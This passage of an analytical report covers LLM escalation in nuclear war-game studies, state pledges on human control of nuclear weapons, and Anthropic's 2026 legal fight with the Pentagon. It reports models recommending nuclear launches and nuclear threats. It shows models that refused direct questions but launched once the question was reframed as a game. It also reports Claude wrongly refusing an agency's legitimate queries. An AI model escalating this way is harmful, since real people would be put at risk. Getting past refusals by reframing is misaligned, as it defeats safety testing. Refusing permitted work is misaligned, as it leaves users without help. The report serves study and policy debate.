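Elbaum and Panter, of the Council on Foreign Relations, argue that users can control much of this behaviour. They replayed the peaceful opening of Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, and made changes that need no technical training. The table shows each version's average escalation score over ten games.

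| Change | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Much less randomness in the answers | 3.33 | 48% |
| A request to weigh goals against the risk of an unwanted reaction | 4.61 | 28% |
| A request to think about de-escalation first | 2.76 | 57% |

To reduce randomness, researchers lowered the model's temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks a less likely next word. Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation helped much less, with a reduction of 8%. The model took no nuclear actions when asked to think about de-escalation. The published average implies only about six such actions across all ten original games, so their absence could partly be luck.

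Elbaum and Panter conclude from these results that calls to restrict LLMs in national security are premature. They chose a weak model with little safety training as a hard test, and the size of the improvement is encouraging. But even the improved versions escalated over the 14 days, and the study did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals. A request for de-escalation could make a model recommend restraint when a firm response would prevent a war.

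Instructions do not always work as intended. When Lamparth and colleagues told the models in their game that the president wanted to avoid escalation, among other priorities, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese ships. The president's first priority was to protect American lives, which may have outweighed avoiding escalation. A planner in a real command would also give a model several goals that conflict.

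Fifty words can make a model less aggressive, but wording can also make it more aggressive, as the framing sentences did to DeepSeek. Whoever writes a military model's standing instructions is therefore almost as important as the company that trained it. Lowering the temperature also has a risk, because it makes answers more uniform, and a model that tends to give bad advice would give it more consistently.

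### The effect of reasoning in Japanese

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that the language of a prompt can matter as much as its content. Nine models advised an imaginary nuclear power, Alpha, on the last move of a ten-round contest with Beta, which had no nuclear weapons. The first nine rounds were fixed within each scenario, and Alpha had already armed its weapons. A launch would eliminate Beta and win the contest at once, with no chance of retaliation. The prompt told the model that Alpha's leaders expected to win, but did not mention civilians or ethics.

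Each model played 30 times in each of four languages, with Alpha losing, level or winning. The table shows the share of runs in which each of four models launched.

| Model | Losing: English / Japanese | Level: English / Japanese | Winning: English / Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
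| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs regardless of language. Using Japanese reduced launches only in models that sometimes held back in English. When Alpha was winning, Sonnet used moral or humanitarian terms in its written reasons in 80% of its Japanese answers and 43% of its English ones. Of the English answers, 1 of the 13 with such terms led to a launch, compared with 11 of the 17 without them.

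In a further test, Touchent told Sonnet which language to reason in. With an English prompt and Alpha winning, Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. It had launched in 40% of runs with the same prompt and no such instruction. The gap between the two instructions suggests that the language of the reasoning matters more than the language of the prompt, but most of it came from the instruction to reason in English, which made Sonnet more aggressive. The instruction to reason in Japanese barely lowered the rate.

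Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about the atomic bombings has linked nuclear weapons to human suffering in a way that English writing has not. Nobody outside the companies can check this against the training data, and the models almost never mentioned Hiroshima. Small differences in wording may also have contributed, because Claude translated the prompts. That is less likely to explain the result for Gemini, which did not translate them.

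Launching was always a winning move in this game, so a high launch rate partly shows that a model understood the rules. The case where Alpha was already winning is more informative, because Alpha could have guaranteed victory with conventional force. GPT-5.2 still launched every time in English, and wrote in one answer that launching removed any remaining uncertainty. A model that considers deaths only when someone mentions them would be a poor adviser, even if it played the game correctly.

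### From the games to a real command

No public evidence shows that an LLM advises a national leader on nuclear use or holds a role like those in the games. Payne writes that nobody proposes to let LLMs make nuclear decisions. The closest case in these studies is the Pentagon tests reported in 2023, in which five LLMs helped plan for a simulated conflict. A real system would probably combine a model with documents, tools and instructions, and planners would check the output. Any of these could make the advice better or worse than the model's alone.

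None of the studies with nuclear options had people play the same game, which is a serious gap. The experts in the Taiwan game had no nuclear weapons, and they were also playing a game rather than handling a real crisis. Without human results, it is impossible to tell whether a model's 20% rate of nuclear threats is higher or lower than that of experienced officers given the same options. Jensen and colleagues want future researchers to collect expert answers, though they warn that even experts disagree sharply.

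Lamparth and colleagues cite research on earlier US war games in which computer models replaced human players. Play became more "rational", but nuclear use also increased. Those programs were nothing like LLMs, so the parallel is loose, but it gives some reason for concern. In both cases the designers had to define winning, and it is easy to leave out costs that are hard to score, such as grief or the collapse of a society.

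Newer versions have also replaced the models in all these studies, so the exact rates are out of date and shouldn't be used to choose a model today. The sensitivity to wording and circumstances is likely to last longer, since it has appeared in models from several companies and in very different tests. But it too needs checking with each new version, because a better model might be less affected.

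### Why a model can pass a safety test and still escalate

Content-safety tests mostly check whether a model produces forbidden text, such as instructions for a weapon. Touchent found that several of the nine models tested, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. When the same decision was presented as a move in a board game, all nine answered, and some launched almost every time. A tester who asked only the direct question would have recorded the refusals as safe and missed how the models responded in the game.

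In the nuclear benchmark, the models seldom refused. GLM, which gave the most invalid answers, declined only five of more than 47,000 requests. A recommendation to threaten nuclear force gives a model little reason to refuse, because it contains no secrets or insults. The advice becomes dangerous only when someone with authority wrongly follows it, and a content filter cannot determine whether that will happen.

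Training a model to be less harmful may reduce escalation. In the game by Rivera and colleagues, the one model trained without feedback from human raters escalated more than the others, according to Elbaum and Panter. But the other models escalated too. GPT-5.2 was remarkably restrained in Payne's open-ended games, so it might have passed a test made up of them. A military command relying on that result would not have known how the model behaves as a deadline approaches.

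Making the model refuse more often would not solve this. A planner can rephrase the question, as Touchent did, and a refusal gives the planner no help finding a peaceful option. A model that always recommended restraint could also mislead, since a firm response is sometimes safer. Content-safety testers can usually agree which answers are harmful, but Jensen and colleagues gave their scenarios no correct answers.

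A more useful test would examine the complete system that planners will use, with its real instructions and documents. Testers would repeat each question many times, in every language the staff use, with different countries and with short and long deadlines. They would also simulate crises from beginning to end, including accidents, and record whether the system's recommendations ever include waiting or calling the other side. Officers who had not seen the system's answers would work through the same cases, so that the command could compare their recommendations with the system's.

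## What states have promised about AI and nuclear weapons

However thoroughly a state tests its own software, a false warning from a rival's software could lead the rival to launch missiles at it. Governments have responded mostly by promising that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons. These promises differ in how much of the launch chain they cover, and no treaty limits AI in nuclear command.

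### The American, British and French pledges

In January 2021, a US national commission on AI recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet from July 2026, lists what governments have promised since. Britain promised in June 2022 that, whatever AI it used in its strategic systems, "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". That wording protects the prime minister's authority but does not mention the information he or she would act on.

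Two months later, Britain, France and the United States made a broader promise in a joint paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises those three, Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states. They committed to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" national decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" means the promise also covers the warnings and advice that leaders receive before they decide. In October 2022, the United States used nearly the same words in its nuclear policy review and promised a human "in the loop". These are political commitments, so a government that broke one would not violate any law, and its successor could publish a different policy.

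The United States next tried to get other countries to accept the same sentence. It included the sentence in a February 2023 draft declaration on military AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. The final version of November 2023 omitted it. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that officials from states without nuclear weapons had questioned the sentence because they feared that a rule about human control might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate.

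Senator Edward Markey and three House members, one of them a Republican, introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act in spring 2023. The bill would have barred the government from spending money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system. The sponsors wanted to turn the Pentagon's existing policy into law, according to *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won't Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons*. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

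Congress did pass a milder text, Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. It states a policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's nuclear order, but it does not prohibit anything. This is the only commitment on the Arms Control Association's list with a basis in statute, and the list includes no later act of Congress on the subject.

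The Trump administration renewed the American pledge in a report for the 2026 NPT conference, promising to keep a human in the loop, without exception, for both "informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The 2022 text required a human for every critical action, but a single analyst reading a machine's summary might satisfy the new wording. The Arms Control Association treats the new pledge as a reaffirmation, and officials may have intended no change.

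### China, Russia, India and Pakistan

American officials also wanted China and Russia to make the promise. In 2024, the US official Paul Dean called it "an extremely important norm of responsible behaviour", according to TechSpot's *US seeks assurance from China and Russia*. That September, nearly 100 countries took part in a summit in Seoul on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 of them adopted a Blueprint for Action that repeats the 2022 sentence from Britain, France and the United States. The Blueprint is not legally binding, according to AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024).

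According to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024), China attended the REAIM summit but did not sign the Blueprint, and the organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. Pakistan endorsed the Blueprint. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, writes (2026) that India has not endorsed any of the REAIM declarations.

On 16 November 2024, two months after China refused to sign in Seoul, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This statement was narrower than the Seoul text because it did not cover the information behind the decision or the execution of the order. In a November 2025 white paper, China added that people must take "the ultimate responsibility" and keep "all relevant weapons systems" under human control, but it did not say which systems are relevant.

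Russia told the United Nations in December 2024 that it considers human control an important constraint on weapons that use AI. It also opposed using the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements, because international law does not define it. In its report for the 2026 NPT conference, Russia went further and said it ensures that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by its top leaders.

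Such wording could permit even Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after a strike on the leadership. The leaders might all have been dead, but the crew in the bunker would have supplied human judgment. Russia could therefore keep the system and plausibly claim to honour its statement. The commander of its missile forces, Sergey Karakayev, also did not rule out a change in December 2024, when he said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons is "currently impractical" (translation by Su and colleagues).

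India's foreign secretary told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". In October, an Indian delegate told the United Nations that such decisions "should be taken by humans", as quoted in News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Pakistan, in a submission to the United Nations, said it supports the principle of meaningful human control over nuclear use and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it.

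### Have seven of the nine made a pledge?

The Arms Control Association's list supports the common claim that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have promised human control. Su and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that Russia and India had no clear official position either. Both can be right, because the clearest Russian and Indian statements came in 2026.

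The count also depends on what qualifies as a pledge. The table shows which part of the launch chain each statement covers.

| Statement | Information and advice | Decision to use | Carrying out the order | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned | National policy |
| Britain, France and the United States, August 2022 | All critical actions | Yes | All critical actions | Political commitment |
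| REAIM Blueprint, September 2024 | All critical actions | Yes | All critical actions | Non-binding declaration |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned | Political statement |
| US Section 1638, December 2024 | Not mentioned | Assumes that the president decides | Yes | Statute, but only a statement of policy |
| Pakistan's UN submission | Not mentioned | Supports the principle | Not mentioned | Political statement |
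| China, November 2025 | Unclear | People bear "ultimate responsibility" | "Relevant weapons systems" | National policy |
| India, February 2026 | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned | Political statement |
| Russia, 2026 | Unclear | People play a "decisive role" | Unclear | Report to a conference |
| United States, May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Report to a conference |

Seven states have officially supported the principle in some form. The United States, Britain, France and India have clearly made commitments about their own nuclear weapons, and Russia probably has. China's joint statement with Biden affirmed only a "need", and Pakistan's submission endorsed only a principle. Only the United States, Britain, France and, through the Blueprint, Pakistan have backed wording that also covers the information behind the decision.

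None of the statements guarantees time to decide. In May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan, and one strike hit an air base close to Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues report that an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said his country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. A human decision made in that time would satisfy every promise in the table, even though the person could check almost nothing before making it.

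### Why no nuclear-armed state supported resolution 80/23

States without nuclear weapons wanted a stronger text. Mexico proposed one in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. The committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The full Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes it as the Assembly's first attempt to address AI in nuclear command.

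The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines that put this into practice and rule out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". States may withhold details for national security reasons. The resolution is not legally binding.

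The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records. China, India and Pakistan abstained. Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, summarise the reasons that delegations gave:

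- Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear-weapon states had done so among themselves.
- Britain, France and the United States objected that the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command. China's reasoning was similar.
- Pakistan argued that the text overlooked risks outside nuclear command, and that it ignored differences in how states manage these systems and what they disclose about them.

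None of these objections is an argument for letting a machine launch nuclear weapons. The objection about benefits is somewhat surprising, since the resolution does not forbid AI in nuclear command. But the resolution lists AI's dangers in that role at length and mentions benefits only for disarmament, so opponents may have feared that others would later use it to argue for a ban.

The resolution also asks for more than most of the pledges. A state could honour the Biden–Xi statement by leaving the final decision to its president, whereas the resolution covers the whole command system and asks states to publish how they control it. The difference in scope is smaller for Britain, France and the United States, which had already promised human control over the critical actions that inform a decision. But they had not accepted that the Assembly could tell them to publish a doctrine. Mennesson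 and Harjani think the nuclear-weapon states wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. Sameer Patil and Rahul Rawat draw a similar conclusion in the Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026).

A second vote that day suggests that the United States objected more broadly than its two allies. The Assembly adopted a general resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5. The United States voted against it, although it had supported a similar text in 2024. Britain and France neither opposed it nor abstained. Klare quotes the US warning about "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over AI.

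### The record in 2026

The NPT review conference ended in May 2026 without consensus, so it produced no joint commitment on AI. The main additions from that process are the national reports from Russia and the United States. In October, the First Committee noted the conference's failure in a Japan-led resolution on nuclear disarmament. The resolution passed with 150 votes, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), but China and Russia opposed it, and the United States and France abstained.

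The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that the five NPT nuclear-weapon states had an official dialogue on nuclear risk that did not cover AI. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* cites a South China Morning Post report of talks on a human-control agreement at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November 2026, but does not report that the countries reached one.

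That account may be unreliable, because Pravda.Ru also wrongly writes that resolution 80/23 prohibits AI from initiating strikes. The Assembly only urged states to rule this out. Pravda.Ru cites the Arms Control Association as reporting that the five powers are holding closed consultations on AI risks. But in its July factsheet, the association found no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put human control into practice. Consultations could have started since then, or they could be about AI risks in general.

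The first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans these weapons outright, took place in early December. According to Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, speakers at a forum held alongside the preparations warned that AI could shorten the time for defusing a crisis. The treaty's 75 members, none of which has nuclear weapons, then called on the nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

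### Why software is hard to verify

Arms control treaties have usually limited things that others can see and count. Satellites can photograph a missile silo or a bomber, and under New START, the last treaty that capped the American and Russian arsenals, inspectors could also count the warheads on a missile. A program isn't visible in this way, and its owner can copy it in seconds, hide it on an ordinary computer, or delete it before inspectors arrive and restore it when they leave.

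A smaller amount of cheating could also matter in nuclear command than in missile deployment. Suppose inspectors can visit 10 of 200 sites, chosen at random. A state that wanted a real military advantage from hidden missiles might need to put them at 20 of those sites, and the inspectors would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one. In nuclear command, a single forbidden program could be enough. If one of 200 systems ran it, ten random inspections would miss it 95% of the time, even if the inspectors could recognise the program immediately.

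Inspectors probably couldn't verify that a state is keeping its promises about AI and nuclear weapons. The same software may sort radar data for nuclear and conventional forces, and a single setting may determine whether it waits for a person's approval. Inspectors would need to understand the code, the data that trained it and the procedures around it. A state that showed them all this would also show them how to deceive its warning system, which would make its weapons less secure. A state that refuses an inspection is therefore not necessarily cheating.

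Engineers could reduce the conflict between secrecy and inspection. For example, inspectors could record a program's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes whenever someone alters the program. On a later visit, they could check that the program was unchanged without seeing how it works. But they could not tell from the fingerprint what the program does, or whether the command post would use a different program in a crisis.

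Physical barriers may be easier to check. Pravda.Ru lists proposals to cut launch systems off from networks that run AI, to pass intelligence through one-way links, and to require two mechanical keys. An inspector can understand how a key works without learning much about the secret system behind it. These measures would help verify that a machine can't launch a weapon by itself, but the people who hold the keys could still believe a false assessment that came through the one-way link.

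*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) concludes that agreements to limit AI in this field are unlikely, because verification would remain daunting even with highly intrusive measures. That judgment is convincing for software that informs a decision, but less so for the launch mechanism, where states could inspect hardware. They would first have to want an agreement, and politics is currently at least as large an obstacle as verification. Daryl Kimball notes in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that New START expired in early 2026. The United States and Russia therefore no longer have a treaty limit even on missiles, which they already know how to count.

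### Measures that need less verification

States could start by agreeing on what their promises mean. Su and colleagues point out that one government may take human control to mean a human in the loop, while another takes it to mean a human on the loop. No government has fully explained which actions are "critical" to informing a decision. If the United States and China disagreed about which actions count, each could believe the other had broken its promise.

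Russia's rejection of "meaningful human control" suggests that arguing over adjectives would not produce agreement. States might make more progress on a list of concrete actions, such as requiring a person to compare every attack warning with sensor data that AI has not processed. They can describe such procedures without publishing code. India has already disclosed that only the political council of its Nuclear Command Authority can authorise nuclear use, while an executive council supplies information for the decision.

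A further declaration would be easy to draft, since most of the wording already exists. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls for the major nuclear-armed states to commit formally to effective human control, ideally in a binding agreement. A binding agreement would be politically harder to withdraw from, but it would not make the software easier to inspect.

Su and colleagues also suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, such as an uncrewed vehicle that carries a nuclear warhead. They believe no such system is in operation yet, though Russia is reportedly developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Other states are more likely to detect a large vehicle in trials than software in a bunker. The ban would probably have to cover vehicles that can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons, and states that rely on conventional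 drones would resist that.

States could also exchange testing methods. In July 2026, a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued an appeal from Rome that called for fail-safe reviews of nuclear forces. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* recommends repeating these reviews as the technology changes. Reviewers would examine whether someone could corrupt the data, who is responsible for each step, and whether people can still interrupt an automated process.

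Each state would review its own systems and keep the results secret, but it could tell others how it tests. For example, an American method for measuring how often tired officers accept a false alarm would also be useful to a Russian command, and sharing it would reveal no American weakness. Su and colleagues cite earlier cooperation on electronic locks for nuclear weapons as a precedent. A state benefits when its rival has better locks or a more reliable warning system. But sharing a detailed test plan could show an enemy which attacks the testers had not considered.

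Rules about behaviour avoid the need to inspect software. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their ships and aircraft should act near each other, and a 1989 agreement covered other dangerous military activities. A similar agreement could require AI-guided underwater drones to stay away from submarines that carry nuclear missiles. The other side could observe a breach if it detected the drone.

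Incident channels are useful even after something has gone wrong. The Moscow–Washington hotline dates from 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and Su and colleagues propose adapting such hotlines to AI. A government could use one to explain that a drone had strayed or that a software fault had caused a military alert. It could also ask about a launch its sensors had detected, which Russian radar crews could not do when they saw a Norwegian research rocket in 1995.

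A hotline requires little verification, because each side can test in peacetime whether the other answers. It is harder to know whether to believe the answer, since an attacker would also claim that a launch was an accident. The hotline is therefore most useful when the receiving state has time to wait for more evidence. It also works only if the person on duty is allowed to admit a mistake quickly, so governments would have to decide in advance who can do that without asking permission.

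### Are unverifiable promises worth having?

Even a promise that nobody can verify may do some good. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call the Chinese–American statement a valuable first step but add that much work remains. A written commitment gives legislators and officers something to cite when a contractor or commander proposes more automation. It may also ease a rival's fear of falling behind, and so weaken one of its reasons for automating its own forces.

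States have unusually little incentive to cheat on a promise not to automate nuclear launch. A secret system deters nobody, so a state that wants to frighten an enemy with one has to reveal it and break its promise in public. A leader might still want a secret system as insurance against a surprise attack. But secretly automating launch offers a state little compared with hiding extra missiles, which would be useful in a war whether or not the enemy knew about them.

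States have much stronger incentives to use AI that processes warnings or drafts options. Faster software is useful even if nobody outside knows about it, and a state may gradually come to rely on it without deciding to break any promise. The pledges are most likely to give people false reassurance about these uses. Su and colleagues cite experts who say that, without benchmarks and rules, commitments to human control provide "little more than an illusion of safety".

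In May 2026, the US government again promised to keep a human in the loop for informing the president's decisions, but an outsider can't tell from that promise how much of the president's information a machine has already selected. In March, according to Kimball, the head of US Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission because they help interpret vast streams of data. The two statements are consistent, since Strategic Command also has non-nuclear missions, and Scharre and Depp think AI in nuclear operations is a lower priority for now than the Pentagon's other uses of AI.

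The promises are therefore more useful for the launch itself than for the advice that informs it. Governments could make them more useful by stating which warning and planning tasks they cover, even if other states could not verify those statements. A rival could then at least ask about a specific practice, and an official who knew of a breach could cite a clear text.

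## Who sets the limits when the military is the customer

Governments that promise human control of nuclear weapons buy much of their AI from companies that have their own rules for how it is used. A company can enforce these rules on the public by reviewing suspicious conversations and closing accounts, but it loses most of that power when the user is a state acting lawfully on a classified network. In 2026, Anthropic fought publicly over this with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

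### A policy the company could not enforce

The most detailed account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), issued in one of Anthropic's lawsuits. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national-security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

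Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its public one. It permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". A program in Claude Gov scored each prompt for risk but could not block anything. Anthropic could not see the prompts or the scores, and it could not change or shut down a model after delivery. If the Pentagon had broken the policy, Anthropic would probably have found out only from a contractor or the news.

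Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also built the two restrictions into its models, but Lin found that the policy for military work was purely contractual, and the government did not dispute the evidence for this. Claude might still have refused some military requests because of its training, but Anthropic would not have known.

### From negotiation to ultimatum

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform. It told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

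Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected to using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare on the grounds that it could not yet do this reliably. His main objection to surveillance was that AI makes possible things that existing law did not anticipate, so a use could be lawful and still abusive.

Amodei discussed these limits by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December 2025 to March 2026. The emails became public at the end of June, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, concludes from them that the dispute was never about access to Claude. In January, Amodei wrote that the limits came from knowing how the models fail, not from second-guessing military operations. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include "any lawful use" wording, which left Michael little room to compromise.

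Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to an Anthropic executive whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept or be designated a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the second threat treated the company as essential to national security, not as a danger to it.

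Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in the uses Anthropic feared, mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that operate without human involvement, as Landymore reported in *Anthropic Blowout With Military Involved Use of Claude for Incoming Nuclear Strike*. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The two sides could still disagree about the contract, because Parnell's statement would not bind a later official and the Pentagon did not want a supplier to have a veto, even over something it had no plans to do.

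Amodei refused the terms on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

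The Pentagon could not stop using Claude immediately. It allowed up to six months for the changeover, and Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

### Could Claude help shoot down a nuclear missile?

During the negotiations, Michael asked Amodei what would happen if the United States came under missile attack and Claude could help stop it. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) dates the exchange to early December and describes hypersonic missiles, while the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) places it in January and describes a single intercontinental missile. Michael may have asked more than once.

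A defence official characterised Amodei's answer as "You could call us and we'd work it out", according to Landymore's summary of a Washington Post report. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence. The official was unnamed and was paraphrasing Amodei, and Anthropic had a strong interest in denying the account.

Michael's later statements narrow the disagreement. In remarks carried by Fine Day Radio, he recalled that Anthropic offered him one exception for a Chinese hypersonic missile and another for a drone swarm. He turned down the offer because he could not predict every case that would need an exception. In a sworn declaration, he said Anthropic's leaders had told him on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call in real time to get an exception. Both sides therefore agree that Anthropic was willing to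 allow missile defence, but they disagree about whether it gave permission in advance or expected a call during the attack.

If Anthropic did expect a call, Michael was right to object, because the call would have taken some of the few minutes available. But officers could have used Claude without calling and argued about the contract later, because Anthropic could not see what the military was doing or switch the model off. A greater danger was that Claude would refuse or make a mistake, which a phone call would not have fixed in time.

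Also, the ban on lethal autonomous warfare probably did not cover this case, since an interceptor aims at a warhead with nobody on board. Steering an interceptor takes fast, predictable calculation, which LLMs are poorly suited to. Claude could more plausibly help beforehand, for example by comparing sites for interceptors, and a person would have time to check that work.

A government or company can reasonably accept automation in missile defence and reject it for nuclear launch. An interceptor destroys a weapon already in flight, and if it misses, the president still has the same options as before. A nuclear launch kills people in another country and may bring retaliation. Firing an interceptor by mistake can also be disastrous, but a single mistake would not normally start a nuclear war.

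The two tasks rely on some of the same warning data. If the software that assigns interceptors also reports that an attack is under way, an error could be passed on to the president. Neither of Anthropic's limits would prevent this, because a president who acted on Claude's assessment would still be making the decision. Landymore quotes Paul Dean, by then at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, who asked how far AI would influence that human decision. A contract that permits missile defence would have to state separately whether the software's output may be used in nuclear warning.

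### Two laws and two verdicts

Hegseth based the designation on two laws. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, and it won one case and lost the other.

| | Defence procurement law (Section 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026, by 2 votes to 1 |
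| Must there be a hostile motive? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Position in November 2026 | Designation struck down | Exclusion in force, with a request for rehearing pending |

In California, Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The Pentagon had justified the designation with a four-page memo by Michael, which warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic could access models it had already delivered, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

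The appeals court in Washington asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's assertion that a possible military operation would break its terms. The court accepted that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA also required malicious intent.

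Lin's order makes that evidence look weaker. The refusals she describes happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the public version of Claude instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve them. She also describes an operation that an Anthropic executive had questioned when talking with a military software supplier, which may be the operation the appeals court meant. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that operation.

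The appeals court's main concern does not depend on those incidents, however, because a wrong refusal in battle could lead to deaths. Both sides also based their case partly on Claude's unreliability. Amodei cited it as a reason to keep the model out of autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon cited it as a reason to keep the model out of all its systems.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that no company can promise safe products if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" leads to a designation, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, as Foretek reported in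 *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

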